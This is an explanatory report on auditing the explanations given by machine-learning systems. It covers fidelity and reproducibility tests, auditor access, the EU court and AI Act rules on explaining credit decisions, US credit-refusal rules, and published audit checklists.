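# Explainability audits of machine-learning systems: repeatable methods and whether they work for complex models

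## What an explainability audit is and what makes it repeatable

An explainability audit uses a stated method to check whether an explanation of an algorithmic system is true of that system and fit for its purpose. The explanation may be a bank's list of reasons for refusing a loan, a heat map over a chest X-ray, or a diagram of the parts of a language model that produce some behaviour. These audits are part of the wider practice of auditing AI systems. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) adopts a definition of an AI audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that apply to a system. He cautions that an audit only produces information, which somebody else has to act on.

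An auditor can check an explanation because it contains a claim. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, split an explanation into a hypothesis about what some part of a model does and the evidence that the hypothesis holds. In one example, the hypothesis is that part of a health model gives a U-shaped risk curve over age, with its lowest point at 50, and the evidence is a short derivation that anyone with school calculus can redo. By this standard, a table of importance scores alone is not an explanation, because it doesn't show how the model uses the features. Merry and colleagues argue against treating certain kinds of model as explainable on sight, a judgment that gives a second auditor nothing to check.

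### Readable and unreadable models

A learned model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters or weights, that a training procedure has fitted to past data. A simple credit-scoring formula might have ten weights, one for each fact about the applicant. The formula multiplies each fact by its weight and adds up the results. If the weight on late payments is minus 30, every late payment lowers the score by 30 points, regardless of the other facts. A reader who has the ten weights has the whole model, and can work out by hand why one applicant scored 610 and another 540.

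A neural network's weights cannot be interpreted one at a time like this. The network passes its inputs through many layers of small calculations, and each intermediate number (an activation) feeds into many later ones, usually through a nonlinear function. The effect of a single weight therefore depends on the other activations, and the same weight can raise one applicant's score and lower another's. Large models also have too many weights to read. Reading a language model of 6.9 billion parameters at one weight a second would take about 219 years, and the list of numbers would not explain what the model does.

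Whether a model is explainable depends on more than its size and type. Merry and colleagues argue that a regression formula can grow too large to explain, while a sparsely connected neural network might still be explainable. They count a model as explainable if someone can explain every part of it and how the parts combine. For example, knowing how a model treats age and how it treats blood pressure does not reveal whether it adds the two risks or multiplies them. They also distinguish a model that is explainable, meaning that a full account of it exists, from one that somebody has explained.

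An interpretable model, such as a decision tree or regression formula, is simple enough that its own structure serves as the explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that post-hoc methods often need no knowledge of the model's internals, only the ability to send it chosen inputs and collect the outputs. A common form is feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributed to an output; LIME and SHAP are the best-known tools. Many attributions are local, meaning they explain one decision and hold only for similar inputs.

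Researchers disagree about whether choosing an interpretable model reduces accuracy. Phillips and colleagues report the view that it does, and also the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's reply that in many cases it does not. The choice matters in practice to an auditor because a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model it describes and can misrepresent it. An interpretable model such as a ten-weight formula avoids this error because the formula itself is the explanation.

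### Behaviour, explanation and process

Suppose a lender's model refuses an application, and the lender tells the applicant that the reason was too much debt. An auditor could examine the model's behaviour, such as whether it refuses women more often than men with the same finances, or how many of the people it accepts later default. An auditor examining the explanation would instead check whether debt really caused this refusal. One simple test is to resubmit the application with less debt and see whether the decision changes. An auditor could also review the process and documents around the model without testing the model, checking who approved it, what data it learned from, and whether anyone wrote down its known weaknesses.

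Passing one of these is weak evidence of passing the others. An explanation can accurately report that a model discriminates by postcode, or give invented reasons for the decisions of a fair and accurate model. The paperwork can be complete in both cases. Phillips and colleagues distinguish decision accuracy (whether the system's judgment is right) from explanation accuracy (whether the explanation correctly describes how the system reached that judgment).

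Audit schemes tend to bundle these matters together. *Familiar methods can help to ensure trustworthy AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, lists explainability, privacy, fairness and safety as the four areas an audit must cover. Only the check on the explanation is an explainability audit in the strict sense, but it usually draws on the other two, because an auditor cannot judge an explanation without observing the model, or judge its fitness without knowing how people use it.

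### Repeatability, reproducibility and fidelity

People call an audit repeatable when a second competent auditor, following the same written method, would reach the same conclusion. The standard vocabulary of measurement science, from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), divides this loose idea into repeatability and reproducibility. Under a *repeatability condition of measurement*, the same operators repeat the measurement within a short time, using the same procedure and measuring system in the same place. Under reproducibility conditions, the operators, measuring systems and places can differ, and the JCGM asks for a statement of what changed and what did not.

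An explanation is repeatable if the same auditor, using the same tool and settings, gets the same result again. It is reproducible if the result stays the same with a different auditor or with different but defensible settings. People who ask for a "repeatable audit" therefore mostly want reproducibility. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) applies the definitions from metrology to machine learning and stresses that both terms describe measurements and mean little until someone states the conditions.

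A repeatable audit also needs the model itself to stay the same, which is easy to forget. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes a credit model that uses annual income and the ratio of debt to income, which tend to move together in lending data. If the model is retrained 20 times on the same data, changing only the random seed (the number that determines the program's random choices), income can come out as the top reason about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. Each ranking may be accurate for the model that produced it. Two auditors, one working before a routine retraining and one after, could therefore report different reasons without either making a mistake.

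Fidelity, which many researchers call "faithfulness", is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. A method can be perfectly repeatable and have no fidelity. For example, a tool that answered "income" for every applicant at every bank would be perfectly repeatable and reproducible, but its answers would provide no information about any bank's model.

Real methods have come close to this. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested methods that produce pictures highlighting the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. It compared the picture for a trained network with the picture for an untrained network of the same design, whose parameters were random. If the picture explained something the network had learned, the two should have differed greatly. For some widely used methods they did not, and an ordinary edge detector, which involves no learned model, produced similar-looking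 images.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in language models. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a language model's activations into features, each meant to represent one concept. Another language model describes each feature, and the description is scored on how well it predicts where the feature is active. On models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the trained model and copies with randomised parameters had similar scores in many settings. The scores differed more in the smaller models.

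These scores fell to about chance level when Heap and colleagues replaced the model's representation of each word with fresh random noise, so they did measure something. Another measure distinguished the trained model from the random copies, whose features mostly responded to one or a few particular words and did not become more complex in later layers. But an auditor who relied on the main score could keep repeating the audit without finding out whether the features reflected anything the model had learned.

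An explanation can also describe its model accurately and still mislead about the world. In *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting*, Iyer (2026) studied models that split each sales forecast into a baseline and the lift from planned promotions, and generated artificial store data in which the true effect of every promotion was known. The main model's explanations passed checks on their stability across random seeds, their arithmetic, the direction of price effects, and their agreement with sales and with a second model. Yet when the artificial merchants favoured promotions in weeks that would have been busy anyway, the model estimated the lift at 1.33 to 1.40 times its true size. The second model also overestimated it, at 1.26 times, so agreement between the two models did not reveal the error.

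An explanation may need to be accurate about the model or about the world, depending on its use. A borrower who was refused a loan wants to know what the lender's model did, so fidelity to the model is enough. A merchant who orders stock based on a predicted rise in sales needs the prediction itself to be right.

Even fidelity has no single accepted measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that accepted tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. One test keeps only the features that the explanation names and checks whether the model still supports its original output. Another deletes those features and measures how far that support falls.

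An invented risk score shows how two fidelity tests can conflict. The score adds 60 points if the applicant has a missed payment, a past default, or both, and 40 points for low income. An applicant with all three scores 100. One auditor's explanation names the missed payment, and another's names low income. The first test keeps only the named feature. The score is then 60 for the missed payment and 40 for low income, so the missed payment looks like the better explanation. The second test deletes the named feature. Deleting the missed payment leaves the score at 100, because the default still counts, while deleting low income lowers it to 60, so low income looks better. Neither auditor has made a mistake. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of test must be justified by the setting in which people will use the explanation. A written method that calls for a fidelity check without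 naming the test is less repeatable, because the result depends partly on which test the auditor chooses.

### Measuring the overlap between two lists

The Jaccard overlap is a simple measure of agreement between two auditors' lists of top reasons. It is the number of items on both lists divided by the number of distinct items on either. If one auditor lists income, debt and account age, and the other lists income, debt and late payments, they share two of the four distinct items, so the overlap is 0.5. The score ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

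The figure depends heavily on the length of the lists. Replacing one reason lowers the overlap from 1 to 0.5 when each list has three reasons, but only to 9/11, about 0.82, when each has ten. Some overlap also occurs by chance, and two auditors who each drew three reasons at random from the same pool of ten would average about 0.2.

Jaccard overlap also ignores the order of the features and the sign of their effects. Two lists can score a perfect 1 even though one auditor found that account age helped the applicant and the other found that it hurt. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that data scientists typically look at the top five to ten features, and that they count a different order or an opposite sign as disagreement, as well as a different set. Of the 25 participants, 21 had often encountered disagreement between methods explaining the same prediction.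 Overlap also measures only whether auditors agree, not whether they are right, so two auditors with the same faulty tool will agree completely.

### Levels of access

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the model's parameters and internal activity. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) also describes outside-the-box access, which covers materials such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's internal test results. *Familiar methods can help to ensure trustworthy AI* divides the range from white-box to black-box access into seven levels, with less detailed audit reports at each step towards black-box access.

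An auditor can resubmit a loan application with less debt using only black-box access, but needs white-box access to test a claim about a circuit, a subset of a network's components that supposedly produces a particular behaviour. Testing that claim requires interfering with those components and observing what happens.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit and works regardless of the system's internals. Casper and colleagues hold that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. White-box access permits stronger attacks on the system and closer interpretation of it, and they want auditors to disclose what access they had. The two positions are compatible, and for explanations the case for going beyond the minimum is fairly strong. An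 auditor who sees only outputs can refute the claim that lower debt would have reversed a refusal, but cannot tell which of several internal routes led to the refusal. Companies still have reasons to limit access. Phillips and colleagues warn that even a series of explanations, pieced together, could expose proprietary details.

### Audiences for an explanation

Whether an explanation is fit for purpose depends on who reads it. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the readers of explanations into four groups.

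| Audience | Examples | Knowledge of the subject area | Technical knowledge | What they need the explanation for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Patient, customer | Low | Low | To understand, contest or trust a decision |
| Operator | Doctor, banker | High | Low | To use the model's output in a decision |
| Regulator or auditor | Compliance officer | Medium | Medium | To assess fairness, robustness and compliance |
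| Developer | Engineer, researcher | Low | High | To find faults and improve the model |

A refused borrower may want to know which two or three facts to change before applying again. An engineer looking for a fault in the lending model may need every attribution for thousands of applications, which would be useless to the borrower. Phillips and colleagues write that a detailed explanation can be accurate but inaccessible, and that a clear, brief one can leave out much of what the system did. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds that the formal documentation regulators and auditors ask for may conflict with the simplicity users want and the efficiency developers want.

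Merry and colleagues offer a partial solution. The hypothesis can be written in plain words for everyone, while the evidence for it stays technical for those able to check it. This works as long as the plain version is still true of the model.

Researchers seldom test whether an explanation helps its audience. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, identified 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability and found that only 128 (0.7%) included some form of human study. Their keyword search probably missed some, but the share would still be small if it were several times higher. An auditor who has to judge whether an explanation method is useful will therefore often find no evidence either way.

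### Questions for any audit

The same questions apply to an explainability audit whether the system is a ten-weight formula or a large language model. What did somebody claim about the system? Who checked the claim, with what access, and against what standard? Would a second auditor reach the same conclusion?

Iyer's retail study tested a claim about the size of the lift from a promotion. The audit was not independent, because Iyer checked models from Iyer's own companion paper. Diakopoulos prefers to call a product team's check of its own work an "evaluation" or "assurance". Iyer had complete access. On the artificial data, Iyer judged the explanations against a ground truth, meaning a known correct answer, and had set pass marks for six of the eight checks before seeing any results. A second auditor could rerun those six checks from the written rules and compare the explanations with the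 same true effects.

The real store records had no such answer key. Iyer tried to build one from historical price differences between shops, but the estimate was noisy, and a placebo test with false dates gave a result close to the real one. A second auditor of these records could follow every rule and reproduce every number, and still not know whether the stated lift was right.

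## A refused phone contract and the legal duty to explain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. It entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" but does not define that phrase. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case that began with a refused mobile phone contract for €10 a month.

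### The dispute over the score

An Austrian phone operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more than it already had.

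Dun & Bradstreet had given CK a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. The decision became final, but the company provided nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, considered the duty already met and refused to act. CK then sued in the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to decide what the company should hand over.

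By then there were signs that the explanation was false as well as lacking detail. The information sent to CK showed a very good credit standing, but the profiling that led to the refusal had classified her as unable to pay €10 a month.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
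- the value that CK received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the other information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR entitles a person to enough information for such a check. It reasoned that otherwise a company could supply incorrect information and the right would be useless.

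### What the Court of Justice required

The Court of Justice held that a person can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show the person which of their data the system used. The court linked this requirement to the GDPR's right to contest an automated decision, since people cannot effectively challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

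A bare formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. A summary that is easy to read but too vague also fails. The phrase "equal weighting" did not tell CK how her data had produced her score, and it may have described a calculation unrelated to the refusal. The court added that a company must explain its system even if the system is complicated.

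The court suggested that one acceptable explanation would be to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that their application would have succeeded if they had €2,000 less debt.

The judgment is less clear about whether the person must be able to verify the explanation. Advocate General Jean Richard de la Tour, who advised the court before it ruled, thought the information had to let CK check for an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. He did not think this required disclosure of the algorithm, which most people could not understand. The court followed him in recognising a right to an explanation, and it required the explanation to be true. But its ruling does not repeat his requirement that the recipient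 be able to verify the link, or provide another way for CK to know that the explanation is true.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, where it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

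This answer is useful for auditing because it gives someone outside the company the material needed for a check. The GDPR also gives data protection authorities a general power to obtain all the information they need for their tasks. An authority could therefore examine a formula that CK never sees, while she receives a plain account of it. This arrangement fits well with Merry and colleagues' division of an explanation into a readable claim and the technical evidence for it. But the court did not say how the authority should use the evidence to test the claim.

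### Confirming the procedure actually applied

An auditor would first need records from the day of the decision: the version of the scoring system, the data it received, the score it returned, and the cut-off that the phone operator applied. If the company has since changed its formula, an explanation based on the current one may not describe how the applicant was scored. The auditor would also need the operator's records, because the operator refused the contract.

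The auditor could then recalculate the score, but a match for one person proves little. Suppose an agency gives a customer 20 points for age, 40 for address and 60 for time at that address, and reports a score of 40. It says the score is the average of the three, but a rule that used only the address would also give 40. A second customer with 30, 90 and 60 points would distinguish the two rules, because averaging gives 60 and the address rule gives 90. The auditor could use the Vienna expert's list of other scores for this test, but would also need the data behind them. That data is about other people, which is why the Vienna court asked whether an authority or court could do the checking instead.

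A counterfactual is easier to test, because the auditor only has to resubmit the application to the archived system with the named input changed. But many counterfactuals can be true at once. If the invented agency's score is the average and the cut-off is 50, the first customer needs 30 more points in total. Raising either the address value from 40 to 70 or the value for time at the address from 60 to 90 would be enough. Two auditors could therefore each confirm a different explanation, and the judgment contains no rule for choosing between them.

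The auditor would also have to rule out the use of a second procedure. Even a perfect reconstruction of the equal-weighting calculation might not show that the company had used it to score CK. The Court of Justice said that if the actual profiling did produce a different result, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference. An auditor would therefore have to trace the score from the company's system to the operator's decision, looking for manual changes, extra rules or a separate product for business clients.

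"Principles" are the hardest part to confirm for a complex model. In a short formula, it is easy to see whether factors are weighted equally. But a plain statement about a neural network, such as "long residence helps", may be true for most applicants and false for the one who asked. The court did not say how closely such a statement has to match the system.

### The AI Act's duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. They also include AI in certain products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, who uses it. A credit agency that builds a scoring model would usually be the provider, and a bank that relies on the score would be a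 deployer.

Three parts of the Act bear directly on explanation, each with a different reader in mind.

| Provision | Who must explain, and to whom | What they must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider to deployer | A system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, with instructions for use |
| Annex IV | Provider to authorities and certification bodies | Technical documentation, including the system's "general logic" |
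| Article 86 | Deployer to the affected person | The role of the AI system in the decision, and the decision's main elements |

*Article 13* requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". Of these, "correct" comes closest to requiring fidelity. But the article requires "an appropriate type and degree of transparency" and provides no way to measure either.

*Annex IV* requires the provider to describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms, what the system optimises for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". A provider could write much of this from the design documents without studying the trained model. "A neural network that estimates the probability of default from 40 facts about the applicant" would be a true account of the general logic, but it would not explain why the network refused a particular person. The annex also requires an assessment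 of the technical measures that deployers need to interpret the outputs. For performance, the provider must report accuracy metrics, justify the choice of metrics, and keep dated and signed test reports, but the annex has no corresponding requirements for the accuracy of explanations.

*Article 86*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer makes a decision using the output of most kinds of system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A bank might comply by saying that it refused an application on two grounds, an automated score and an unstable income. This explains the system's role in the decision, but not how the system produced the score.

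The right in Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so CK would still rely on the GDPR. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, says it is questionable how much Article 86 adds once the GDPR is read as containing a right to explanation, but argues that Article 86 can still be useful. Its clearest use is for decisions that a person makes with the help of a score, because the GDPR provision in CK's case covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing and Article 86 has no such limit. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let consumers challenge decisions effectively. This is close to the purpose that the Court of Justice found in the GDPR.

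### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026. It did not change the wording of Article 13, Article 86 or Annex IV, but it changed when the duties apply and to whom. Article 13 and the documentation duty now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as credit scoring, 16 months later than planned. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products, one year later than planned.

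The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain, because the right applies only to high-risk systems and the amendment postponed the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that it has no "high-risk" system to explain until then. The refused applicant could reply that the legislators postponed other parts of the Act and left Article 86 in force.

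If a provider lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant start date, the Act's duties apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Further units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. Neither the amended article nor the recital explaining it mentions retraining. This omission matters for credit models because retraining on the same data can change the top reason for a refusal. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

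Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones, may supply the Annex IV material in simplified form, using a template that the Commission must produce. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 where product safety law already gives equivalent protection, so that some duties, potentially including Article 13, can be limited for the products that law covers. An auditor may therefore find much less documentation for one high-risk system than for another.

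### Bank supervision and reasons for refusing credit

Financial supervisors expect banks to understand and control their own models. For 15 years the main US text was SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by informed people independent enough to question a model's developers. Reviewers were to check whether the design was sound, monitor the model in use and compare its predictions with what happened.

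US agencies replaced SR 11-7, their model-risk guidance for banks, on 17 April 2026. The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces material such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. It therefore still covers a bank's conventional scoring model, but not a language model that drafts the reasons for a refusal. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions has a model-risk guideline, E-23, which covers AI and machine learning and takes effect in 2027. Such guidance may produce the records an auditor needs, but it does not entitle a refused borrower to anything.

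In the US, separate laws entitle people refused credit to reasons, whatever kind of model the lender uses. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require the lender to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must relate to factors that the lender actually considered, though the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If a credit score from a reporting agency contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to disclose that score and the main factors that lowered it.

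The official commentary on Regulation B goes further than the European texts by describing ways to select the reasons from a scoring system. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Another uses the average for all applicants. Both methods are acceptable, and they can produce different reasons. In this invented example, the lender names the two largest shortfalls.

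| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall | Average for all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 40 | 10 | 55 | 25 |
| Account age | 10 | 15 | 5 | 30 | 20 |
| Existing debt | 20 | 35 | 15 | 36 | 16 |

The first method gives existing debt and payment history as the reasons. The second gives payment history and account age. The two lists share one of three distinct reasons, a Jaccard overlap of one third, although both methods use the same model and applicant and neither contains an error. An auditor who knew which method the lender had chosen could reproduce its list exactly, but one who picked the other permitted method might wrongly conclude that the lender had given false reasons.

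### The missing test of fidelity

The European texts describe even less of a method. The Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure actually applied, and the AI Act requires correct instructions and meaningful explanations. None of them specifies a test of fidelity, a pass mark, or how much disagreement between two auditors would count against an explanation. Some flexibility is sensible, since a test suited to a ten-factor score may be useless for an image classifier. But a regulator could require each company to name its test in advance and keep the model version it tested.

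Harmonised standards are the obvious place for such detail. These are European technical standards that the Commission has referenced in the EU's Official Journal, and a company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. They had not supplied the detail by July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council cited the delay in standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The *Technical documentation guideline* (2025) from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, refers readers to international technical standards on management systems, risk and bias, which only partly overlap with explanation.

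The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, and the guidance on Article 13 could describe a test. Under Annex IV, a provider that has applied no harmonised standard must describe in detail the solutions it adopted instead. For explanations, this means the provider chooses the method others will use to judge its system.

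## Standard audit procedures, from the EDPB checklist to formal scoring

An auditor who finds no test of an explanation in the law has to take a procedure from elsewhere. Galdon Clavell (2023) wrote one, *Checklist for AI Auditing*, for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. The Spanish authority initiated the project, and the EDPB published the checklist in June 2024. According to a notice on the EDPB's *AI Auditing* page, the views are those of an outside contractor and not necessarily the Board's, so the checklist binds nobody. Most of it concerns data protection and bias, and only a handful of its questions address explanation.

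### The checklist applied to a hiring model

Suppose a retailer uses a model to rank applicants for shop manager jobs. The model combines several hundred decision trees and turns 40 facts about each applicant into a score from 0 to 100. Recruiters interview everyone who scores at least 70, and the software sends each of the others one reason for the rejection. One applicant scores 55, and the reason she receives is "too little management experience".

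The audit starts with a model card, a short document about the model, its data and its intended use. The retailer's team would enter the version, the suppliers, the sources of the training data, the input variables, the error rates, and how a rejected applicant can ask for a review. The auditor then goes through eight kinds of document, such as a data protection impact assessment, and marks each as available, unavailable or not applicable.

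One entry on the card is "explainability profiling", which Galdon Clavell (2024), in *Proposal for AI leaflets*, defines as a "description of all tests performed to test the explainability of the system", together with their results. She does not specify any tests. The retailer could complete the entry by reporting that it ran SHAP on 50 applications and that its recruiters found the charts helpful.

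Next the auditor draws a system map, which the developers correct and complete. It separates the model (the trained trees) from the system (the recruiting software, with its cut-off of 70) and from the whole process, here from application form to job offer. The most direct questions about explanation come at this stage. The auditor asks whether the model is "appropriate in terms of simplicity and intelligibility", considering its efficiency, quality and accuracy, and whether the explainability of the code is documented, so that the code is readable and its logic easy to follow. The auditor also looks for evidence that applicants can learn about the system's logic and its consequences, and that someone can trace the data from input to output. If the code is inaccessible, the auditor asks whether anyone has reverse-engineered the rules.

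The question about code fits ordinary software better than a learned model. The retailer's code might be a few hundred well-documented lines that train the trees and add up their results. Reading it would not show why the applicant scored 55, because the score depends on the trained trees.

The auditor then looks for "moments and sources of bias" by following the data through eight transitions, from the world into the data set and finally from the model's decisions back into the world, and checking how each could introduce unfairness. The retailer's model might have learned from managers' ratings of past employees, which would carry over the managers' prejudices. At this stage the auditor also checks whether the developers' test plan includes white-box tests, and whether they have set a threshold for when similar inputs produce results that differ too much. Galdon Clavell doesn't suggest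 a figure for this threshold.

The auditor then tests for bias by defining the groups that need protection, comparing the model's outputs with a benchmark, examining the training data and calculating fairness metrics.

An adversarial audit is an optional stage in which the auditor gathers evidence from the live system, for instance by interviewing users or submitting fake profiles. Galdon Clavell recommends it mainly for finding hidden bias, but also for checking that the company's information is complete and accurate.

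The auditor could test the rejection reason directly with fake profiles. Suppose the auditor resubmits the rejected application with six years of management experience instead of two, and the score rises from 55 to 57. The auditor then restores the original two years, removes a one-year career break, and gets a score of 74. The reason the applicant received was misleading, since more experience would hardly have helped her. The retailer could have completed every compulsory stage without anyone finding this out.

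The audit produces an internal report, a public report and periodic follow-ups. The public report must propose how often to repeat the audit and which metrics to use, which should make later audits easier to compare with the original. Galdon Clavell writes that a system passes only if its developers have addressed issues such as impact and proportionality, but she sets no pass mark for any of them.

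### Where two auditors would agree

Two auditors who followed this procedure at the retailer would agree on some steps and not on others.

| Stage | What both would record in the same way | What depends on judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Version, inputs, which documents exist | Whether a missing document has a good excuse |
| System map | Whether a version history and digital signature exist | Whether the trees are simple enough |
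| Sources of bias | Whether the developers wrote down a test plan | Which kinds of bias are likely |
| Bias testing | The arithmetic, once they have chosen the groups and metrics | The choice of groups and metrics |
| Adversarial audit | Scores for identical fake profiles on the same model version | Which profiles to submit |
| Reports | The topics covered | How serious each problem is, and how to fix it |

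The choice of metric can matter a lot in the bias tests. Suppose 150 of 600 male applicants and 60 of 400 female applicants reach the cut-off, so the selection rates are 25% and 15%. Galdon Clavell suggests starting with the difference between the two rates and their ratio. The difference is 10 percentage points, but the checklist does not specify which group goes first in the ratio, so it could be 1.67 (men first) or 0.6 (women first).

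Another metric on her list, equal opportunity, compares only the people who are suited to the job. If 300 of the men and 120 of the women are suited, and the model selected only suited people, it selected half of the suited men and half of the suited women. Auditors who choose different metrics could therefore report either a large gap or no gap from the same data.

The question about simplicity leaves just as much to the auditor's judgment, because the checklist has no rule for how much accuracy a company should give up for a readable model. A ten-weight formula might rank the applicants almost as accurately as the trees, and one auditor might think the small gain in accuracy justifies using the trees while another might not.

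### Audits by employees, consultants and accountants

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) introduces an audit procedure for a company's own employees to use before a product launches. It is called SMACTR, after its stages of scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The paper illustrates the procedure with two invented products: a photo booth that detects smiles and a tool that screens for child abuse.

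In the scoping stage, the auditors review the system's intended use and assess its likely social impact. They then map who worked on the product and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method common in aerospace that searches systematically for what could go wrong. They collect documents such as model cards, test the system with inputs designed to provoke the failures on their list, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. Finally, they compare the results with the company's ethical principles and agree on a plan for fixing the problems. For the child abuse tool, the company might cancel the project.

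Internal auditors can see training data and intermediate versions of a model that outsiders usually cannot. Raji and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that these auditors also share an interest with the company they are auditing. Their SMACTR framework includes no specific test of explanations. They expect "high variability in approach" at the testing stage because the right tests depend on the product and the organisation. They do not set an acceptable level of performance, but they hope that ethics audits could eventually have thresholds like those in safety engineering.

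Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven (2022), in *Algorithm Auditing*, treat explainability as one of four areas to assess, alongside robustness, bias and privacy. They link it to something at each stage of development:

- how the team collected and labelled the data
- a dictionary of the variables
- the complexity of the model
- extra tools that help people interpret the results
- the interface and documentation of the finished product

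These are sensible places to look. The retailer's dictionary might show that a variable called "continuity" counts the months since an applicant's last career break. But even a complete dictionary would not show whether the reason given to the applicant was what lowered her score. Koshiyama and colleagues also point out that a simple type of model can be hard to explain if its developers have heavily transformed the inputs.

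Koshiyama and colleagues' seven levels of access run from white-box access to "process access", where the auditor can only observe the system indirectly. At the levels in between, the auditor may lack the input data, the model's architecture or its training objective. If an auditor states the level, a second auditor who reaches a different finding can consider whether different access might explain it. Koshiyama and colleagues also want businesses to be able to choose a level of disclosure they are comfortable with. This is a risk when auditing explanations, because a company could choose a level that rules out the decisive test.

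Financial auditors check a company's accounts against existing rules. Lam and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, adapt this approach to AI in what they call a criterion audit, where an external auditor assesses a company against criteria fixed in advance. As an illustration, they derive criteria for the bias audits that New York City requires for certain hiring algorithms.

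A criterion for explanations could take the same form. For example, the retailer might have to show that, in at least 95 of 100 randomly chosen rejections, changing the stated factor to a typical value raises the score by five points or more. Two auditors with the same model and the same 100 cases would reach the same verdict. They might still disagree about the thresholds of 95 and five, but they would do so openly and before the audit.

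Galdon Clavell departs from the financial model by expecting algorithmic auditors to propose solutions and monitor how the company carries them out, which she notes financial auditors do not do. Her approach may get problems fixed sooner, but at the next audit the auditor could be judging the results of their own advice.

| Procedure | Who audits | Access | Test of explanations | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
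| Galdon Clavell's checklist | Regulator or other auditor, working with the developers | Documents, developers and data; outputs alone can be enough for an adversarial audit | Questions about documents and simplicity; no named test | None |
| SMACTR | The company's employees | Full internal access | None specified | Left open |
| Koshiyama and colleagues | Left open | Seven levels | Matters to examine at each development stage | Left to certification or other standards |
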